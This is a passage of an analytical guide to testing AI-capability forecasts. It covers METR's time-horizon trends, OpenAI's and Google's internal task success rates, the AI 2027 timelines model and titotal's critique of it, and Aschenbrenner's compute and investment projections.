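METR published its next attempt on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025.

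The models did much worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were clearly below it. Presumably METR still might not use a design that is only just above the bar.

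These judgment tasks are at least as relevant as the week-long ones to a memo that predicts automated AI research. Companies have improved their models at code and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check. This training is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show and people may disagree about it. The horizon on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while research judgment improves at a different rate.

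Timing people on longer tasks also takes more expert labour. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a one-week task takes about a month of labour. Failed attempts do not count towards the average. Judgment tasks also need human graders. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a drop of about 20%, partly because old models scored lower and newer ones scored higher. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. If the true doubling time is 20% longer or shorter, it grows about 47-fold or 320-fold instead. These figures all assume that the trend is exponential, which is also uncertain.

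### A tenfold jump can be easy or hard

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian find that the first is much easier for an AI than the second.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They used item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the students are AIs and the questions are tasks.

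The resulting curve rises fairly steadily, except for a nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. There, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI, so a model that improves a little can move up the chart a lot. GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, was near the start of this stretch. The new curve predicts results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried, although for most individual AIs the gain is too small to be sure of.

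This correction weakens the memos only slightly. It mostly changes the estimates for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and hardly changes those for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also find that their model's ability score, rescaled but not converted into minutes, follows almost the same line as METR's chart. So the chart may track AI ability well even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

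Their result is more troubling for forecasts because the longest tasks in their data take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it flattens again, models might progress quickly from week-long tasks to month-long ones. If it rises steeply, that progress might take years. A memo that extends the line to tasks of a month or a year assumes that neither happens.

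Horizon measurements also rest on the assumption that the test tasks resemble real ones. In software, the time a task takes humans has predicted AI success well overall, but the link was weak when METR tried the same approach on video understanding. The better test of a horizon is how AI performs on jobs that someone needs done.

### How AI does on real work

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update. It estimates how often AI agents complete, without help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

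That is fast progress, but it falls well short of a 50% success rate on tasks that take a working week. Success also varies widely with the kind of task, and a single horizon for "research" would hide most of that variation. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

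Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Ramez Naam concludes from it, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, that Google's AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

The research group Epoch AI tried a third approach by giving six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score combining many benchmarks. Even the models with the highest ECI scores were therefore not good enough for Epoch's own work.

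### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses the company data to argue directly against the forecasts. He says that benchmark-based estimates overstate the length of real tasks that AI can handle at 80% success by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, and that the gap is growing.

Naam's benchmark figures are estimates. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points on the ECI, so a model's ECI score gives a rough estimate of its horizon even if METR never tested it. Naam puts the real horizon at OpenAI at 16 minutes, so his 33-fold gap implies a benchmark estimate of nearly nine hours. For Google, a real horizon of 9 minutes and a 41-fold gap imply about six hours. An error of five ECI points would double or halve either gap.

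The 16-minute figure is higher than OpenAI's own data would give. Naam raised it to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in agents' tools. Both adjustments make the AI look better and narrow the gap, so they don't inflate his result.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of both claims. We can match each success rate to the midpoint of its task-length range on a doubling scale, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, and then draw the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

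| Point on the curve | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 51 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The last figure for 80% agrees with Naam's partly by luck. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 34% instead of 35%, that figure would be 20 minutes, and the doubling time would fall to about 10 months. Most of the points in the table are also below two hours, outside the range of task lengths covered by the success rates used to calculate them.

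Even so, the table shows why the argument about growth is hard to settle. At 80% success, the real-world horizon has barely moved, as Naam says. At 50%, it has been doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Growth is also visible without fitting a curve, since agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half that long. The gap is also smaller at 50%, about 18-fold if METR's working week means 40 hours.

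Part of the gap may come from METR's unit, which is the time a task takes people who are new to the project. Naam notes an existing estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied, only 3.3-fold of the 33-fold gap would be left to attribute to the messiness of real work. Naam replies, correctly, that his gaps are much larger than tenfold, but a 33-fold gap still fits METR's expectation that horizons vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

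The mix of tasks can also distort the growth rate. METR gives every model much the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

How much the gap matters to a forecast depends on how fast it closes. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If each takes 3.6 months, agents would handle real tasks of nearly nine hours, at 80% success, in about 18 months, or around spring 2028. This assumes that real-world horizons double as fast as METR's, which Naam denies. Closing the gap would take about two years at one doubling every five months, and about eight years at one every 19 months.

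Naam also says that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. But the scenario ran faster than its authors' median forecasts, and Naam grants that they had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones. His figure is therefore strong evidence against reading the scenario as a schedule, but weaker evidence against the authors' forecasts.

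His claim about the size of the gap is well supported. A memo that cites a week-long horizon as evidence that AI can take over a week of someone's job claims far more than METR measured. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker, because it covers a few months at one company and depends on the success rate.

### Four questions for any capability chart

- Who made the tasks, and how many decide the result? METR gets free computing credits from the major AI companies but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The choice of tasks is a bigger worry. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most. The majority were security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train on, so one or two extra successes could lift a model's horizon noticeably.
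- Which success rate does the chart use? If it is 50%, look for the 80% version before believing any sentence in the memo about AI doing a job unaided.
- Which models are missing? METR says that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.
- What counts as success? AA-Briefcase, a test built around office projects that last several weeks, scores each piece of work against a list of criteria. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of the tasks.

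## Test the curve drawn through the data

Even a perfect capability chart covers only the past. A memo's dates come from fitting a curve to the chart's points and extending it into the future, and very different curves can fit the same points. The best-documented dispute over such a curve concerns *AI 2027*, whose team published its simulation code and replied at length to one critic's detailed objections to it.

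### How the AI 2027 model produced its dates

The model forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does a leading company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated the arrival date in two ways.

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend. It starts in spring 2025 with METR's 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It stops when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, a threshold Lifland put at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

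Nobody knows the right inputs, so the program repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing most of the inputs at random from a range. The doubling time, for example, falls between 2.5 and 9 months in 80% of the runs. Lifland made growth exponential, with a constant doubling time, in 45% of the runs. Growth is superexponential, with a shrinking doubling time, in another 45%, and the doubling time gets longer in the remaining 10%.

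The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts later, once AI matches the best humans on METR's RE-Bench research tasks. From there it extends the time horizon to tasks that take a few weeks, then adds a guess at how long it will take to close each remaining gap between test tasks and a real job. Lifland's median guesses included three months for coping with very large codebases, six for working without automatic feedback, and five and a half for anything he hadn't thought of.

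With Lifland's inputs, the median arrival date was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. His overall forecast was later, 2030, because he expected the factors missing from the models to mostly cause delay.

Growth in the AI 2027 timeline model speeds up for two separate reasons, which are easy to confuse. In every run, AI speeds up AI research, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. In the superexponential runs, each doubling also needs less progress than the one before. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz admits in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the two reasons confused him at first.

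### Deriving the superexponential curve

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that each doubling in the superexponential runs takes 10% less time than the last. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal turned this rule into an equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025).

Call the starting horizon H₀, the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α, which is 0.1 here. The first doubling takes T₀, the second T₀(1 − α), the third T₀(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up this series, n doublings take

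t = T₀ (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings after a time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon has then grown by a factor of 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

When α is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket shrinks to zero, so raising it to a negative power gives a larger and larger number. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, around the end of 2028, because the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. After that, the formula no longer gives a meaningful horizon, and when titotal tried it for 2030, the answer contained an imaginary number.

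| Months from the start | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 5 working years |
| 45 | about 6 working weeks | infinite |

The two curves are almost the same for a year. By the third year they differ by a factor of more than 100.

The superexponential curve also makes the disagreement about the required horizon look unimportant. Jurkovic requires a month and a half and Lifland requires ten years, which is 80 times as long. If the doubling time stays constant, AI reaches those horizons after about 45 and 73 months, a gap of 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months, a gap of eight months.

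### What titotal found

The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/α, so the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. A Reddit user had already tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the exponential runs took much longer. Starting 60 billion times lower delays reaching a ten-year horizon by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the superexponential one.

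titotal also objected that the simulation varied neither the starting horizon nor α. Every superexponential run used exactly 10%, and the write-up didn't explain why. Leaving aside any speedup from AI research, the curve reaches Lifland's ten years after 51 months if α is 5%, 37 months if it is 10%, and 28 months if it is 15%. That is a spread of almost two years from a number that the model treated as known.

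The next test was a backcast, which runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past. The backcast implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same document, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The superexponential curve also missed METR's earlier measurements once titotal included the research speedup, and the exponential curve matched them only loosely.

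A side note in *AI 2027* showed a curve rising through METR's data. The model did not produce this curve, though many readers took it for the model's forecast. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulation used 10%. The first version of the graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo later plotted new METR results on versions of this graph and presented them as support for their forecast, although Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call.

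titotal's most general objection would apply to almost any forecast of this kind. METR's chart then had 11 points, and titotal fitted two curves to them. One was the superexponential formula, with α at 8.4%. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", also grows faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite. Each has three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit is negligible. For 2030, the first curve predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

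titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, while endorsing none of them.

| Assumption | Horizon of a month and a half | Horizon of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the fast rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
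| "Quadexp" | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Events have since ruled out the first two rows. METR's long-run rate now looks too slow as well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports doubling times of roughly 3.5 months in 2025 and a big jump at the start of 2026.

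But the new data still don't show whether the growth is exponential or superexponential. For November 2026, 20 months after the model's starting point, the formula with α at 10% gives an 80% horizon of about 12 hours, while a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 5.4 hours. Naam's benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI's models is nearly nine hours and could easily be off by a factor of two. The two curves don't separate clearly until 2027.

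### What the authors conceded and what they defended

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, accepts several of these points. The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for the mistakes they found.

The bad backcast came from a coding error. The model assumed that AI was making algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland meant the program to interpolate only the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, but it interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway along, it used a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87, so it sped up research too early. Correcting the error moves the median nine months later.

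It also makes the superexponential curve match METR's past data much better. The team admits this was luck, since it hadn't run the model backwards before publishing. The exponential curve now fits the earliest models worse.

The team apologised for the graph and then found another error in it. Each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon got 15% easier, but according to the caption, it was each doubling of the horizon itself. In its defence, the team says the model's central path ran lower than the graph in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger support beside the model's real output. That is probably right, but readers could not tell from the graph.

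Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. About 18 months of the 27-month delay came from a revision in May 2025, and Lifland credits Johnson, the less famous critic, with suggesting or inspiring every change in it. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, added 13 months.

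The team did not back down on superexponential growth. It now thinks 45% was too low, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland puts the figure at about 90% for two main reasons.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI better than people at every coding task would succeed on tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. A curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so the doubling time has to shrink at some point. An infinite horizon requires only that the AI never falls behind people as the tasks get longer.

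His other reason is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes slightly better planning and error correction, which help with every part of every long job. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples, and tutorials for short tasks are plentiful while examples of year-long projects are scarce.

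The argument from infinity is a good argument about where the curve ends, but it doesn't show when the curve gets there. The horizon could double at a steady rate until 2040 and only then shoot up. When AXRP's interviewer asked why infinity should arrive in 2027 rather than, say, 2053, Lifland said this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

He chose the size of the effect partly by asking himself how much harder some jumps are than others, before looking at what his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes about 93% as much progress as the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied about 70%. The team settled on a median of 92% for its next model. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 56 months at 92% and in 15 months at 70%, so the result depends mostly on one person's sense of how coding projects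 work.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the equation that economists usually use for such growth, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a fixed date. The *AI 2027* curve is of this type, with r at about 1.15. But if dA/dt = A log A, A outgrows every exponential and always stays finite. Ord is writing about capability in general, so his doubts about infinity apply less directly to a horizon measured against people. His mathematics still shows that evidence of acceleration is not, by itself, evidence for a date when the horizon becomes infinite.

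The team replies to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Under this rule, halving the starting horizon delays the forecast by five months, which seems sensible. But the published program didn't apply the rule. thezvi thinks the test exposed a fault, though one that doesn't affect the forecast unless someone starts the model near nanoseconds.

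titotal and the team still disagree about what such models are for. titotal wants a model to have a strong theory behind it or a record of matching data before anyone bases a life decision on it, and thinks this one had neither. The team replies that people have to decide anyway, and that someone who goes to law school without thinking about AGI has in effect assumed it is far off. It argues that "vibes" plus modelling is better than "vibes" alone.

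This model's history counts against that defence, at least in part. Lifland's time-horizon model gave August 2027 at first and November 2029 after the corrections. His overall median, which included his intuitive adjustments, was 2030, so his judgment was much closer to the corrected result than the original model was. However, because the model was written in code, strangers could find a nine-month error in it, which they couldn't have done with an intuition. A model like this is useful for working out which guesses matter, but its dates deserve much less trust, especially before anyone else has checked them.

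### The simpler model of August 2026

The team released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025, but the shape of the curve was still a problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. Changing just one of them, the factor by which successive doublings get easier, can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

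In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged this weakness and added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Subtracting 1 gives the extra speed, so an uplift of 2x is an extra speed of 1, or 100%. The simple version of the method assumes that this extra speed doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

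months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Months needed | Date, counting from August 2026 |
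|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |

The present uplift currently matters most because people disagree about it so widely. Lowering it from 2x to 1.2x delays the Automated Coder by a year, while using the shorter doubling time brings it forward by six months. But for errors of the same relative size, the doubling time matters more. Doubling the doubling time extends the wait from 21 months to 42, while halving the present extra speed adds one more doubling, or five months.

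The two inputs can also be wrong separately. The 3.5-month figure comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. If the staff always overstated their extra speed fivefold, their answers would still show the right doubling time, because the error cancels out. But the starting value would be too high, which would make the forecast almost a year too early.

The choice of target matters less here than it did with time horizons, which is an improvement. The fuller version of the model uses a target of 32x instead of 20x, which adds less than four months, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the required horizon made a difference of 28 months on an exponential curve. The weakness now is the short history, because those surveys cover only seven months and the forecast extends three times as far ahead.

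### Five checks for a fitted curve

1. Vary each input over the range that informed people actually dispute, one at a time, and note how far the date moves. Often the argument is over which years to count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives METR's doubling time as 196 days over 2019–2025 but 131 days since 2023. Getting from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes ten doublings, so this choice alone is worth 21 months. Such revisions move real forecasts. The *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months. Older forecasts have the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the sensitivity of the models that compare AI with the brain "extreme", since modest changes in one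 estimate can shift their dates by decades.

2. Run the curve backwards. With a five-month doubling time, an uplift of 2x in August 2026 implies 1.08x in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Six people, most of them connected with the AI Futures Project, had estimated AI's effect on software research at that time, and their average was 1.09x. The match is mildly encouraging. But both figures are guesses by overlapping groups of people, and the second covers research as a whole, where the effect should be smaller than in coding. Sometimes a backcast is impossible. Kwa built a rival model with only eight parameters, whose median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, but he doubts that anyone can test it on earlier years because AI automated so little before 2025.

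3. Fit a rival curve, then see how it does on later data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 of METR's models. It matched the data closely and put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at June 6, 2025. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling had to be below about five hours. METR measured 12 hours for a model released in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The fit had looked good partly because it minimised errors in minutes and not on a logarithmic scale, which gave the older models almost no weight. Ge and his co-authors had offered the curve only to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. It turned out to be at least as fragile.

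4. Ask what would bend the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that horizons grow in proportion to growth in computing power. Under OpenAI's own projection of its future computing power, horizons of one month at 80% success arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Their model rules out by assumption that better software alone could keep progress accelerating, so someone who expects exactly that will find the delay too long. For curves that bend upwards, Ord's question is how quickly each generation of AI can produce the next. Growth can reach infinity only if that time shrinks towards zero, and he expects it to hit a floor first.

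5. Compare the written method with the code. The *AI 2027* write-up fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores and found that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal discovered that the simulation never used this fit. It used date ranges that each forecaster had typed in, and Jurkovic's most likely date was in 2025. The team replied that the fit had informed those ranges, clarified the write-up, and conceded that the RE-Bench step basically had no purpose. Readers who can't follow code can still check whether a quantity has the same value throughout. One of Lifland's guesses assumed that horizons would be doubling every three months at a stage where, by titotal's calculation, the superexponential runs had them doubling every 1.2. They can also redo the arithmetic. A footnote in the team's reply uses GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes to calculate a doubling time of about four months since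 the model's publication. It counts 3.2 months from April 1 to August 7, 2025. The calendar gives 4.2, and the doubling time becomes 5.3 months.

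## Check whether the money, chips and power can keep growing

The fitted curves leave out what has been driving the trend. Much of it has come from companies spending more each year on chips and the electricity to run them. If they can't keep increasing that spending, AI progress will probably slow too, so a memo that extends the trend has to show that they can. Aschenbrenner's series is the best one to test because readers can now compare its yearly figures with the actual results.

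### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner starts with the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (about 4 × 10²¹ calculations), GPT-3 (about 3 × 10²³) and GPT-4 (between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵). He estimates the total increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He adds one or two OOMs for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute.

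He bases his forecast on yearly rates. Computing power for the largest models had grown by about half an OOM a year for a decade and a half. Algorithms seem to have improved about as fast. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell by about half an OOM a year. The estimate for language models is similar but less certain.

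Together the two halves add up to one order of magnitude (OOM) a year. He expects about five OOMs by the end of 2027, which fits that rate because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a little over five years earlier. The figures look inconsistent only because he calls the period four years.

He leaves the third ingredient, "unhobbling", out of the sum. He gives examples of how large these gains can be. Training on human feedback made a small model as popular with raters as a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. In METR's early agent tests, better training and tools raised GPT-4's score from 5% to nearly 40% with the same underlying model. He admits that these gains are hard to convert into OOMs, yet he relies on them to explain how a chatbot becomes something like a remote colleague.

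### From the sum to AGI

Adding up inputs gives an amount of effective compute. To get from there to "AGI by 2027", Aschenbrenner relies on a scale of school grades, in which GPT-4 is a smart high-schooler and the next jump should reach the level of an expert. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argues that the date rests on assumptions that need further scrutiny. The school-grade scale is the assumption that needs it most.

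The high-school label comes mainly from exams, where GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers. But METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes, while a smart high-schooler can work on a project for weeks. Grading GPT-4 by the length of the tasks it could complete would have placed it much lower, and the next jump would start from that lower level.

The age scale also becomes uninformative in the range his forecast needs. He says in an aside that AI is developing at about three times the pace of a child. If GPT-2 was four years old in 2019 and GPT-4 was 17 in 2023, the same pace makes the 2027 model 30. A 17-year-old can do far more than a four-year-old, but how much more a 30-year-old can do than a 17-year-old depends mostly on what the person did in those years.

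The weaker claim that large increases in inputs have brought large increases in ability, and will probably do so again, has held up well. Situational Awareness predicted agents that could work independently on a project for weeks, and METR's latest results come close to that on work that a program can check. But OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks show that AI can't yet do a researcher's whole job, which the narrow definition of AGI in Situational Awareness requires.

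### How his figures have turned out

The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives rough figures for every second year from 2024 to 2030. Many are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, first released in 2022, that would provide the same computing power. The best source for checking these figures is Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though Epoch calls its estimates for individual companies tentative.

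| Aschenbrenner's figure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows about 3.2x a year | 4x to 5x a year, with little data after early 2025 | Slightly ahead |
| Largest cluster has about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | About 500,000 at an Amazon site in Indiana at the end of 2025; xAI was aiming for 1.4 million in 2026 | About on time |
| World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 | Close to $1 trillion | About a year ahead |
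| Tens of millions of H100-equivalents shipped in 2026 | About 33 million | On time |
| AI worldwide uses as much power as 5% of US electricity production in 2026 | About 3.7% at the end of 2025 | On time |
| One company earns AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Anthropic was approaching $45 billion in May | Behind |

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock tripled that year, so about 13 million of them were new. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. At that rate, companies would sell about 33 million in 2026. OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts of power for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the 16 million that were probably running worldwide needed as much each, they drew about 18 gigawatts, or 157 terawatt-hours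 (TWh) a year.

In mid-2025, the largest confirmed training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, well behind the roughly 300,000 his trend called for. Revenue started on schedule, with Microsoft reporting AI sales of $13 billion a year in January 2025, but then fell behind. If Anthropic was the company closest to $100 billion in May 2026, the forecast was off by about one doubling, or six months on the trend he was extending.

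The table leaves out the algorithmic half of the count because outsiders can't measure it well. The leading companies stopped publishing their efficiency gains, and the public evidence up to mid-2025 is consistent with anything from about 0.2 to 0.8 OOMs a year. Over five years, that range runs from a tenfold gain to a ten-thousandfold one.

The physical forecasts have done well, including the forecast that AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, which many people found absurd in 2024. But investment came earlier than he forecast and revenue came later, which is awkward for him because he expects revenue to pay for the investment.

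### When spending passes 5% of GDP

Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, and how soon that limit matters depends on how fast spending is growing now. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that nine large companies, five American and four Chinese, will make capital investments of $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025. TrendForce expects a further 60% rise in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion.

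Epoch AI says that $1 trillion is about 3% of US GDP, which makes GDP about $33 trillion. If GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation and investment keeps growing by 60% a year, investment will pass 5% of GDP in 2028, rising from 4.4% in 2027 to 6.7%.

| Companies counted | 2026 spending | Yearly growth | First year above 5% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine largest | $957 billion | 106%, as in 2026 | 2027 |
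| Nine largest | $957 billion | 60%, as forecast for 2027 | 2028 |
| Nine largest | $957 billion | 30% | 2029 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $730 billion | 37% | 2030 |

The last row uses *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald adds up the four companies' own guidance for 2026 and thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027. None of the rows counts SpaceX, which now owns xAI and plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027. Adding it to the nine companies would move the second row's date to 2027.

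Spending 5% of GDP isn't a hard limit. Aschenbrenner notes that British railway investment in the 1840s came to about 40% of GDP over ten years, or 4% a year on average. The comparison with US GDP is also rough, because some of the companies are Chinese and some of the spending isn't on AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, adds that the United States imports most of what goes into its data centres. But if spending grows 60% a year, it will reach 10% of GDP in 2029 and nearly 16% in 2030, far beyond any single-industry boom on Aschenbrenner's list. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster by then, spending growth will slow sharply before the end of the decade.

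### Whether revenue can repay it

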